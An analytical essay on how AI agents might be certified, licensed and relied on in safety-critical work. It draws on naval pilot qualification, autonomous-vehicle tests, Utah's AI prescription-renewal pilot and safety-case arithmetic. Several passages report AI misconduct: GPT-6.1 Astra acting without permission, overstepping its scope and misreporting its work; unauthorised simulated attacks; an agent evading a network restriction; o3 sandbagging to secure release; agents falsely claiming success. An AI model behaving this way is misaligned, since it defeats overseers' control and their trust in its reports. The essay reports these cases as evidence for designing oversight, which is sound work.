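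The agent tests barely measure this ability. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in tau-bench the policy is always right, so any departure from it counts as an error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) chose tau-bench partly because its explicit rules make it possible to measure whether agents follow them. That is a sensible way to measure obedience, but an agent could get a perfect score and still work through a checklist meant for 30,000 feet while the aircraft descended towards a river.

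Giving an agent the pilot's authority would require confidence that it recognises a real emergency, departs from the rules no further than necessary, and reports truthfully what it did. The aviation rule takes all three for granted in a pilot. Recent evidence on the last two is discouraging for AI agents. In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standard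 for staying within scope and authorisation or for telling users what work it had performed.

The same model had improved at persisting when a task became hard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the Journal it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI has yet to establish what caused the decline, so it may have nothing to do with emergent misalignment. But this is another case in which a new version got better at one thing and worse at another that matters more for safety. The news reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. OpenAI did catch the problem before release, as testing is meant to do.

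The earlier GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its permitted target in OpenAI's own test, but that result didn't carry over to a different test by the UK AI Security Institute. Mint reports that the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised simulated attacks on software suppliers. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

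Procedures can also give another person or system the job of stopping an agent, but they have to act quickly. The plant with the leaking pipe, for example, has ten minutes in all. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint.

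### How the US Navy comes to trust a pilot

The Navy certifies aircraft and pilots in different ways. Engineers review evidence about an aircraft and certify that a qualified pilot can fly it safely. A commanding officer then decides whether a particular pilot's judgment is good enough. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, asked what could replace that decision if the aircraft had no pilot. Costello, a serving naval officer and doctoral student, interviewed officers who make these decisions about pilots.

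He chose the helicopter aircraft commander, the pilot responsible for a naval helicopter. After basic training on the type, a pilot joins a squadron for about three years and first qualifies as a second pilot, with tests in emergency procedures, navigation and night flying. To become a commander, the pilot needs at least 500 flight hours, including 150 in helicopters, and must complete a syllabus of increasingly difficult flights. Seventeen events, totalling 36 flight hours, cover landing at unprepared sites, such as a field or a gap between buildings.

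The candidate then faces an oral board of about two hours. Costello sat in on three boards in two squadrons. Most members were well senior to the candidate, which was meant to create stress. A junior officer asked about facts, such as oil pressure limits. The senior officers described situations and asked what the candidate would do, to see whether the candidate could think beyond the rules. One commanding officer liked to ask about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, a question with no right answer.

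The board makes a recommendation, but the commanding officer makes the final decision, which Costello calls a matter of trust in how the pilot will act when things don't go as planned. The method is subjective, and he gives no figures on how well it works, though he mentions several fatal accidents in the previous fifteen years that followed naval aviators' decisions about landings. But a commanding officer has seen the candidate at work for a long time, in far more situations than an exam could cover, and no buyer has that much experience with a new version of an AI agent.

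### Turning the landing decision into a specification

Navy pilots judge an unprepared landing site with a checklist called SWEEP, for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello turned it into eight yes-or-no questions for a computer. For an H-60 helicopter, they require:

1. a circle 75 feet across for the landing
2. a slope of no more than 5 degrees forward or aft and 2 degrees to either side
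3. no obstructions in the circle that would hinder a safe landing
4. a headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5
5. at least 10% more engine power than needed
6. a site below 3,000 feet
7. a safe route in
8. a safe route out if the landing has to be abandoned

Eight yes-or-no questions have 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations of answers, and the computer may land only if all eight are yes. It keeps checking the answers during the approach. If one changes to no, the helicopter flies the escape route back to its starting point and looks for another site. It keeps looking until it has only enough fuel left to return to base.

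Within these limits, the computer can choose freely. On an empty football field in calm weather, it could land anywhere between the 15-yard lines, and nobody would need to predict the exact spot. Costello proposed certifying what the aircraft will not do, instead of everything it will do. He wrote the conditions in the language of PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and showed that they were logically consistent. Four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots agreed that a computer meeting these conditions could safely make the landing decision, provided the assumptions behind the conditions held.

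Almost all the difficulty is in those assumptions. One of them is that the computer can tell which obstructions are dangerous. The proof shows that a site with a dangerous obstruction will be rejected if the computer recognises the danger, but PVS cannot check whether the computer will recognise it. Costello says that his analysis falls well short of a formal verification of real software. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) similarly argues that verifying a drone's decisions against part of the Rules of the Air, as earlier work did, is necessary but not sufficient, because human pilots also have the experience to cope with the unexpected.

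### What happened in the air

Nobody had used Costello's eight-question protocol in flight, so he looked for an existing aircraft to test the rest of his method. Aurora Flight Sciences, a US aircraft developer, had fitted a UH-1 helicopter with a laser scanner and software that chose landing spots. It did this under a contract with the Navy's research office, to demonstrate technology for delivering supplies to Marines. A qualified pilot on board could take over at any time. The software checked each spot's size, slope, obstacles and wind and planned an escape route, but it did not check elevation or engine power.

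Costello analysed 21 flights between December 2017 and May 2018. He used the six flights in Virginia, which the test team had scripted, to judge whether the system met its contract. He used the other fifteen, flown at a Marine base in the California desert and mostly during a real exercise, to judge whether it could do the job.

| Situation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cases placed in the landing area (Virginia) | It chose spots clear of them |
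| Golf cart driven into the landing area during the approach (Virginia) | It broke off and flew the escape route |
| Dust cloud that hid the ground (California) | It landed |
| Desert scrub (California) | On the first flight it accepted two of four sites, though the pilot thought the helicopter could land at others |
| Sandbags that Marines had laid to mark the landing point (California) | It treated them as obstacles and chose another spot, so the pilot landed at the marked place |
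| Marines short of water, in an area with thick vegetation (California) | It couldn't find an acceptable spot, so the pilot landed by hand |

The software made 33 landings in Virginia and 46 in California without the pilot having to abort one for safety. By the arithmetic used for crew trials, 46 successes in a row give 95% confidence that at least about 94% of such landings would be safe. Costello still concluded that the software was unsuitable and that the Navy would not certify it. The officers who qualify helicopter commanders agreed unanimously.

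They had good reasons, because the count covers only the landings the software attempted. It treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle, while a pilot would know that the rotor's downdraught would blow a tumbleweed away. It stopped searching once it found an acceptable spot, even if there was a better one nearby. On one flight in Virginia, the pilot took over to land closer to some senior officers who were waiting to see the helicopter, because the software had no information about them. Most of its mistakes were on the side of caution, partly because of a large safety margin set for a demonstration, but caution can still do harm when people are waiting for water.

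The more dangerous failures came outside the landing task. On 12 December 2017, the software misjudged the height of some trees and flew close to them after take-off, and the pilot took over. The next day it cleared the trees on the same route. On 23 January it planned a path through other trees, and Costello writes that it would have crashed if the pilot hadn't intervened. The scanner had detected the trees, but the software needed several seconds to add them to its map and plan a way around them. Aurora added a delay before departure, and the problem did not appear again. This fix was simple and could be tested in flight, but the successful flight on 13 December had not revealed that the fault was still there.

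### What has changed since 2020

In February 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter flew for about half an hour over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody on board, in a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The flight showed that the aircraft could fly a planned route by itself, but not that software has a commander's judgment.

The larger change is in the software available. Aurora's system could only measure the sandbags. A general-purpose model with a camera might well recognise them as a marker, and someone could tell it in ordinary words where the senior officers were standing. Costello's officers worried about a machine that could do only what its programmers had anticipated. GPT-6.1 Astra failed differently, by continuing when it should have stopped and asked.

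Costello's method suits this problem better than his original one. A general-purpose agent could choose the landing spot, and conventional software could reject any spot that fails one of the eight questions. The plant with the leaking pipe already works this way if its agent can command only twelve valves. The same limits would apply if the model were retrained or replaced.

The limits do bring back the tumbleweed problem. If the conventional software rejects every object 11 inches high, the agent's better judgment about tumbleweeds makes no difference. But if the agent can overrule the software, the limit no longer protects anyone from an agent that misjudges an emergency or gives a false account of one. As the reactor rule suggests, the agent could explain why it wants to exceed the limit, and a qualified person would have to approve before it went ahead. That person would need enough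 time to check the request and enough practice at landing helicopters to know when to refuse.

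## Can an AI agent hold a licence?

The person who approves an agent's request to exceed its limits would probably hold a licence or similar qualification, and an agent that did skilled work might hold one too. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) sets out how an authority could license military robots. They wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US Department of Defense.

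A driving licence combines five features. The authority tests drivers before issuing one. The licence limits what the driver may do; a car licence, for example, doesn't cover buses. Many places also lift restrictions in stages, for example by initially barring new drivers from driving late at night. The authority can revoke the licence. It also names one person, so it is clear who is responsible for bad driving.

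A single driving licence can do all this because the same person passes the test, drives the car, fears losing the licence and pays the fines. With an AI agent, a model passes the test, while one or more companies fear losing the licence and pay the fines.

### A driving test for a car

In May 2012, Nevada officials gave a driving test in Las Vegas to a Toyota Prius that Google had fitted with self-driving software, and the car passed. Records that *IEEE Spectrum* published two years later showed that Google had chosen the route and limited the road and weather conditions. Google's engineers also had to take control twice, which would normally cause a learner to fail. But Nevada's licence only let Google test its cars on public roads with people on board to take over, so the exam did not need to be strict.

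Since September 2014, California has required anyone who tests a self-driving car on its public roads to hold a permit (Kopytoff, 2014, *Will we need a learner's permit for self-driving cars?*).

The idea of examining the car itself has come back. On 11 June 2026 EDGAR, a Volkswagen van converted by the Technical University of Munich, drove a route through Berlin three times while three independent teams from TÜV, Germany's technical inspection organisations, scored it. According to Komarov's *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam*, the regulators cared more about trying out the examination method, which could later shape European approvals, than about how well the van drove.

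Sebastian Pfotenhauer and Markus Lienkamp, researchers at the same university, are among the advocates of such exams. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue that familiar routines like driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. They are probably right, since most adults know what a driving test involves and few have read a safety standard. But an exam can also lead people to trust a machine too much, because those who see it succeed at one task tend to expect too much of it at others. Hyundai has already used the format for publicity. In *Watch driverless Hyundai take American driving test*, an accredited examiner assesses one of its self-driving cars by the criteria she uses for people, but the test was not official and the car got no licence.

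Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, proposed a driver's test for automated vehicles in 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that no test could prevent all crashes, and that a company confident enough to deploy a large fleet should find a basic competency test easy. Such a test would identify companies that are not ready, but passing it would not show that a company's vehicles are safe.

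A human driving test also leaves out abilities that examiners take for granted. Li, Zhang and Kaloudi, in *Could We Issue Driving Licenses to Autonomous Vehicles?*, give the example of a driver who notices that the car is taking longer than usual to brake, realises that the road is slippery and slows down. Examiners don't test this because they regard it as human nature. Li and colleagues would license a self-driving car much as a city licenses a taxi driver, by checking its training, its "mental health" (whether anyone has hidden malicious code in it) and its "physical health" (whether its sensors and controls work). They say the test must also cover whatever people do better than machines, and they take their list of those abilities from a comparison made for space missions that closely resembles the Fitts list. An examiner who relied on their list would check for the weaknesses of earlier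 machines and could miss the unusual weaknesses of a language model.

### Widening the permission in steps

Tate and colleagues would base a licence on what they call dependability cases rather than on one exam. Each has a claim about how the system will behave, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. For a drone, the claim that it will not crash into obstacles might rest on a narrower claim that it can detect buildings in flight. For the agent in the plant with the leaking pipe, the main claim might be that it will close the right valve within ten minutes of an alarm, and one narrower claim would be that it can tell which of two overlapping alarms came first.

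Testing these claims requires what software engineers call an oracle, a standard outside the system that separates good behaviour from bad. Tate and colleagues compare its parts to an answer key, a grader and a score. An oracle doesn't have to specify the best action in advance. Choosing a path through rough terrain is hard, but anyone can see afterwards that a vehicle has got stuck. The leaking pipe is easier to judge because a simulator records which pipe leaked and which valve closed. Tate and colleagues expected that some oracles would always depend on human experts.

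The authority would then license the system for the missions and conditions where the evidence is strongest, and add others later. In their example, a reconnaissance drone has trouble with strong winds, and with trees and buildings. It might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, then one for strong winds or for obstacles, but not both together, and finally one for general use. The separate step matters because a drone that can handle wind or trees alone may still be blown into a tree. Two such conditions give four combinations, but ten give 1,024, so an authority can't test them all and has to decide which conditions are likely to interact.

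Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, also at the University of Michigan, made the best-known objection to stepwise licences for machines. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) reported that they favoured a licensing test, partly because sensors and software differ between manufacturers as abilities differ between people. But they rejected the reasoning behind graduated licences for young drivers. A teenager who drives by day for six months becomes a better driver in general. A self-driving car, Sivak said, either has the hardware and software for a situation or does not, and experience in other conditions will not help it. They allowed one exception, for a maker that was confident about everything except snow and darkness. It could get a provisional licence excluding both, then a full one when an improved car passed an unrestricted test.

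Sivak and Schoettle are right that a fixed model doesn't improve with practice, but a graduated licence also lets the authority learn about the driver. If an agent isolates 300 real leaks without a mistake, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time on leaks like those. That is a good reason to start with a narrow licence and low stakes. But agents can be excellent at one emergency and bad at a similar one, so extending the licence to a different kind of leak requires separate evidence.

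Some agents also keep notes from earlier tasks, which Sivak and Schoettle had no reason to consider in 2015. Such an agent may improve with experience, or it may write down a false lesson and keep applying it. Tate and colleagues, who planned for systems that learn, concluded that testing such a system might never end, and they call for continuous certification in a companion volume.

A licence's limits are easier to enforce on an agent than on a person. A doctor can write a prescription that her licence doesn't cover and answer for it later. An agent's owner can put conventional software between the agent and the pharmacy to reject any prescription the licence doesn't cover, whatever the agent decides.

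### Utah's prescription renewals

The nearest thing to a licensed AI practitioner so far is in Utah, which in January 2026 announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

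Utah's arrangement for AI prescription renewals has most of the functions of a licence, though it isn't formally one. State and federal law do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement lasts 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The AI can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

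A patient proves their identity, names the drug and answers questions about side effects and changes in health. The AI checks the prescription history, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. In the first phase, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In later phases, only a sample of renewals is checked. Healthesystems reports that pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and may refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

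Accounts differ on how the AI would move past the first phase. In Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, says that physicians review the first 250 patients before the drug is dispensed and the next 1,000 afterwards. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug and a random 10% after that.

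The difference is large, because 250 patients with one renewal each, spread over 190 drugs, come to little more than one renewal per drug. If physicians found nothing dangerous in 250 renewals, the state could be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous renewals was below 1.2%. That limit would apply to a single category under the founders' version, but only to the list as a whole under Mello's. Sampling afterwards adds evidence slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, a 10% sample would find one dangerous renewal for every 10,000 issued, and the nine other patients with dangerous renewals would already have received their drugs.

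### What the reviewers found

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The figures below convert the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* to counts per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, a second thought renewal appropriate | 43 |
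| AI recommended renewal and neither physician thought it appropriate yet | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician, who agreed with its caution | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a physician, who thought it too cautious | 87 |

At least one physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals (the first two rows). However, a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 that the first physician accepted, and had questioned one in twenty, they would have added 33 doubtful renewals, more than the 22 in the table. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

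The first physician agreed with the AI on about 85% of all requests. Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the gap is a good reason to make a company repeat its tests under supervision.

The results also show how hard it is to establish the correct answers for this job. When a first physician asked for more information, the second usually disagreed, so some of the AI's "errors" are matters on which doctors differ. Nobody has yet reported how the patients fared. A physician who agrees with the AI is judging only the information it collected, and it may have failed to ask about something important.

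After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses. The office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October, nine months after the announcement, a physician still had to approve every renewal.

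Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after the system was live, and in a letter of 20 April it strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test, with a physician reviewing every refill in the first phase. That answers the worry about immediate harm, but the board also had reason to object to being left out of the decision to start, since it has the most experience of deciding who may practise medicine. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

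One criticism was that the AI usually can't see a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) conceded that those records matter most for long-term conditions, because a drug that was safe last year may not be safe for someone whose kidneys have since deteriorated. But it pointed out that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills based on their own dispensing records. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records. It also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed from the list, and a physician's visit at about 90 days for patients on certain blood thinners. A good licence would contain limits like these, which the state wrote after doctors and pharmacists had criticised the first version.

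In October Utah widened the experiment to other companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three new pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments to new patients, and Expect Fitness will assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders. Clinicians will review the decisions at first. The state has added outside evaluators, according to Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. This isn't the stepwise widening that Tate and colleagues had in mind, because Doctronic's record on renewals gives hardly any evidence about whether another company's AI can judge a photograph of someone's skin.

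### Licensing AI as a doctor

Writers in medical journals have begun to debate whether AI should get something closer to a doctor's licence. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed a licensing framework for AI modelled on the one for clinicians. A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI system count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, if the state allows it and the FDA has authorised the system.

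The main argument for a licence is that device regulation fits general-purpose models badly. The FDA usually authorises a device for a stated use, such as finding strokes on brain scans. A language model can discuss any symptom, and nobody can list all its uses beforehand. A doctor's licence doesn't list every use of the doctor's skills either. New doctors pass exams, then spend years handling thousands of cases under supervision before they practise alone.

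A doctor's licence can be broad because doctors are trusted to recognise when a case is beyond them and refer the patient to someone else. Utah's reviewers found the AI cautious in a narrow task, which is encouraging, but it was following a short list of drugs. Nobody has comparable evidence for a model working across all of medicine. Until there is some, an authority would have to write narrow limits into any AI licence, which would make it much like a device authorisation. The period of supervised practice is the useful part of medical licensing to borrow, since device makers don't normally go through one after approval.

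Mello has been fairly positive about Utah's safeguards. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in *JAMA Health Forum*, notes that the programme could help patients who struggle to renew prescriptions because of cost or a shortage of providers. According to TechTarget, she is concerned about accountability and scope creep, the gradual spread of a permission beyond the task that justified it. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown that the system is safe.

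### Is an updated model a new candidate?

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, given the cases where reviewers found the AI too cautious, the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would probably please patients, but the published results would then describe a system no longer in use. A version that holds back fewer cases may approve some of the 87 that reviewers thought it should have approved, along with some of the 193 that it was right to hold back.

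A doctor doesn't have to retake her exams after a training course, because examiners can assume she still has most of the abilities they tested. That assumption is unsafe for an AI model. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on other subjects, and replacing it with a newer model can change all of it at once.

Treating every update as a new candidate would be the safest rule, but hardly any agent would leave its first phase. Developers release new models every few months, and Doctronic spent at least nine months in phase one. The rule might also push companies to keep an old model with known faults, since they would lose their licence by fixing it. Tate and colleagues described the same difficulty for engineers, who must do further work to license a system again after changing it, because the change may undermine arguments on which the first licence depended.

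As a compromise, the FDA can authorise a medical device that uses AI together with a plan for changing it. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and changes that stay within the plan need no new application. Such a plan could cover a change in how readily Doctronic's AI passes cases to physicians, if the company had said in advance what error rate it would accept. The approach would not work for a switch to a different model, because nobody can describe that in useful detail in advance.

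A company that switched to a different model could easily rerun the old exam by giving the new model the same cases and comparing its answers with the physicians' judgments on file. But the patients would not be there to answer new questions. If the new model asked about a symptom that the old one ignored, the record would contain no answer, and if the new model forgot to ask something, replaying the old conversation would hide the omission. The authority would therefore still need some new cases under supervision, though it could ask for fewer if the replay went well. All of these new cases should be reviewed before any drug reaches a patient.

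Licensing an agent works only if the authority knows when the model has changed. The licence should therefore name the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools, much as a reactor operator's licence names the plant.

### What withdrawal deters

Revoking a person's licence stops them from doing more harm, and the threat of it makes others more careful. Revocation prevents further harm at least as well with agents. Utah law lets the state immediately remove a participant whose AI breaks legal requirements or the terms of the participant's agreement, according to FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*. A company can also stop every copy of an agent within minutes.

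It isn't clear that the second effect exists for an agent, which has no salary or reputation to protect. Nobody should want to give it a reason to fear losing its licence either, because it might then conceal its mistakes, as some people do. In a similar case, OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed chemistry questions when a high score would have prevented its release.

The threat of losing a licence has to influence the company, and there is evidence that it does. In October 2023 a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented information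 about them. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and GM ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024. Other factors, including cost, contributed to GM's decision, but most companies in the business probably learned from the case to be honest with the regulator.

Suspending Cruise did little harm to passengers, who could take another taxi. A model that works in many places would be harder to suspend. A plant can replace one operator with another, but if the same model ran the control rooms of fifty plants, withdrawing its licence would leave all fifty without an operator on the same day. The authority would be tempted to wait for more evidence, so the threat of suspension would lose some of its force just when the model had become important. An authority could prevent this by making each plant show, as a condition of the licence, that it can manage without the agent, either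 by keeping enough practised operators or by making the process safe to shut down.

An authority can grant limited permission. Tate and colleagues suggest that software could compare the system's decisions with the oracle's during operation, and recall the system when they diverge too often. They also describe how such a check can fail. On the Boeing 787, the software that corrected misaligned transponder data also tested for the misalignment. Nobody monitored that software, so the developers didn't know how often the fault was happening. The people who can withdraw an agent's licence should see a running count of its failures, including those the system corrected itself.

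### Whose licence is it?

Driving rules treat the driver and the car as separate, but a self-driving car combines them, as an engineer who tests autonomous shuttles pointed out in the World Economic Forum's *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (2018). The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) advises against personifying AI. It recommends treating AI as a tool and keeping the responsibilities of people distinct from the requirements for machines. Giving the licence to the car, or to an AI agent, would go against this principle.

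Blanks and colleagues take a similar view in their white paper for the standards body ASTM. They distinguish authority (the power to make decisions), responsibility (the duty to carry out a task) and accountability (the obligation to answer for what was done). They think people can delegate the first two to software, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable. They expect accountability to stay with the airline or other operator, which buys, sets up and maintains the automation and writes its procedures. An airline likewise remains accountable for the work when it sends an aircraft to an outside repair shop.

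The comparison with a repair shop is fair only if the operator can find out what the automation does and change it. Blanks and colleagues recognise this and say the maker must provide some insight into how the system decides and let the operator configure it. A plant owner who rents a model over the internet may get neither. Holding owners accountable would still encourage them to choose a supplier carefully, but they couldn't fix any faults they found in the model.

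The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides accountability among several parties. A company, normally the maker or the software developer, must answer for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives. It must be of good repute and have the money and competence to meet its obligations. If nobody on board or nearby could take over during a journey, a separately licensed operator is responsible for overseeing it. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a proper request and remains responsible for things like insurance. The government can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and managers who give false safety information can be prosecuted. Under the Act, the vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers plan to have the full system running in the second half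 of 2027, so it is still untested.

The Act's most useful idea for other fields is its protection for the person in the seat. The researcher Madeleine Elish has used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A physician who approves hundreds of AI renewals, nearly all of them sound, risks ending up in that position, as does an operator who has six minutes to overrule an agent about a leaking pipe.

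Utah's contract with Doctronic did not settle in advance who would be accountable for the AI's mistakes. The company told Fortune that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI, which would hold the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor. But its terms of service said the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's policy office found these clauses four months into the pilot and proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Under Utah law, the state isn't responsible for claims arising from the programme, so a patient harmed in the early months might have had to argue in court about whether anyone was accountable. Fox 13 reports that August AI's agreement has clearer liability terms.

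Under the UK's division, the licence to run the agent at the plant with the leaking pipe would go to the plant owner, who controls the valves, the procedures and the staffing. The developer would need its own authorisation for the model and would answer for faults in it that the owner could not have found. It would also have to tell the owner and the regulator before changing the model. The operator on shift would answer for her own decisions, provided she had the time and information to make them.

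## How much can a safety case rely on an AI agent in an operator's place?

Before the regulator lets an agent take the operator's place at the plant with the leaking pipe, the owner has to show that the plant will still be safe enough. Engineers in hazardous industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Here, the owner has to state in the safety case how often the agent will fail to close the right valve within ten minutes of the alarm.

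This example reuses the invented figures from the discussion of credit for operators. The pipe leaks once in ten years, one leak in ten would ignite with somebody nearby, and the company accepts one serious accident in 100,000 years. The plant's protections together may therefore fail at most once in 1,000 leaks.

### Counting simulated leaks

The table applies the arithmetic for crew trials to the agent. For each failure rate, it gives the number of simulated leaks needed to show that rate with 95% confidence, and the accident rate if the agent were the plant's only protection.

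| Failure rate to show | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | one in 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | one in 10,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | one in 100,000 years |

Few plants could run enough drills to get a human operator past the first row. An agent could work through 2,995 simulated ten-minute leaks in three weeks, or in a day if the owner ran many copies. Real leaks are too rare to provide this evidence. A hundred plants with one such pipe each would have ten leaks a year between them, so collecting 299 would take thirty years.

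The owner has to set the number of trials in advance. An agent that fails slightly more than one time in ten still has nearly a 5% chance of a clean run of 29, so a company that started again after every failure would eventually get one.

Each trial also has to test the agent on a different leak. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three AI models read official web pages about nine chemicals and list the hazard statements, ten times per chemical. One model, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 runs. That would put its failure rate below 3.3% if the runs were 90 separate demands, but only below about 28% if the ten runs on each chemical count as one demand. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that the truth lies between these extremes and that their own estimates are probably too precise.

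### Do the trials resemble real leaks?

Engineers call the mix of demands that a system meets in use its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds the profile into the definition of reliability, which is the probability that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of demand, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the agent's failure rates on them, then

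overall failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

Suppose the agent never fails on ordinary leaks, but one leak in twenty sets off overlapping alarms, and the agent picks the wrong valve in 30% of those. Its true failure rate is 1.5%. If the simulator produces only ordinary leaks, the agent will pass all 2,995 trials, and the failure rate in the safety case will be fifteen times lower than the true one. If the simulator had the right mix, the agent would have only about a 1% chance of passing even 299 trials without a failure.

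The owner may not know how often leaks come with overlapping alarms. Suppose the plant's records cover 20 leaks, one of them with overlapping alarms. Tunctürk and colleagues use a method that adds a few leaks of unknown kind to the records. With two added leaks, the share with overlapping alarms could be anywhere from 1 in 22 to 3 in 22, which puts the agent's failure rate between 1.4% and 4.1%. Simulating more leaks would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about how often alarms overlap at the real plant.

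Combinations of problems are especially hard to cover in testing. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of 16 models on plain tasks, on versions with one added hazard, and on versions with several. Collateral damage occurred in 1.5% of runs on the plain tasks and 20.0% of runs with several hazards. Nearly a fifth of the failures with several hazards appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. An owner who tested the agent with a broken sensor, and separately with a misleading alarm, could still miss what it does when both happen at once.

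The models also falsely reported success in 27.4% of runs on the plain tasks and in 61.4% on the combined ones. The safety case should therefore never depend on the agent's own report that it has closed the valve, and the flow meter can confirm the closure instead.

Relying on simulator trials also means assuming that the agent would respond to a real leak as it does to a simulated one, which may not be true of a model that recognises a test.

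### Work that nobody listed

Engineers can list most of the kinds of demand in the sum for the leaking pipe, but not for an agent that does whatever the shift asks of it. Suppose the night shift starts asking the agent to reorganise the maintenance schedule, and it takes a cooling pump out of service at a bad moment. The 2,995 simulated leaks provide no evidence about how well the agent schedules maintenance, so the safety case doesn't cover this use, even if the agent is good at it.

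Extra work could also affect how the agent handles leaks. After six hours of talking about maintenance, it may interpret an alarm differently than a fresh copy did in the trials. The owner can avoid this by starting a new copy for each alarm, with the same instructions and tools as in the trials and no other duties. Operators can ask their other questions to a separate copy that has no access to the valves.

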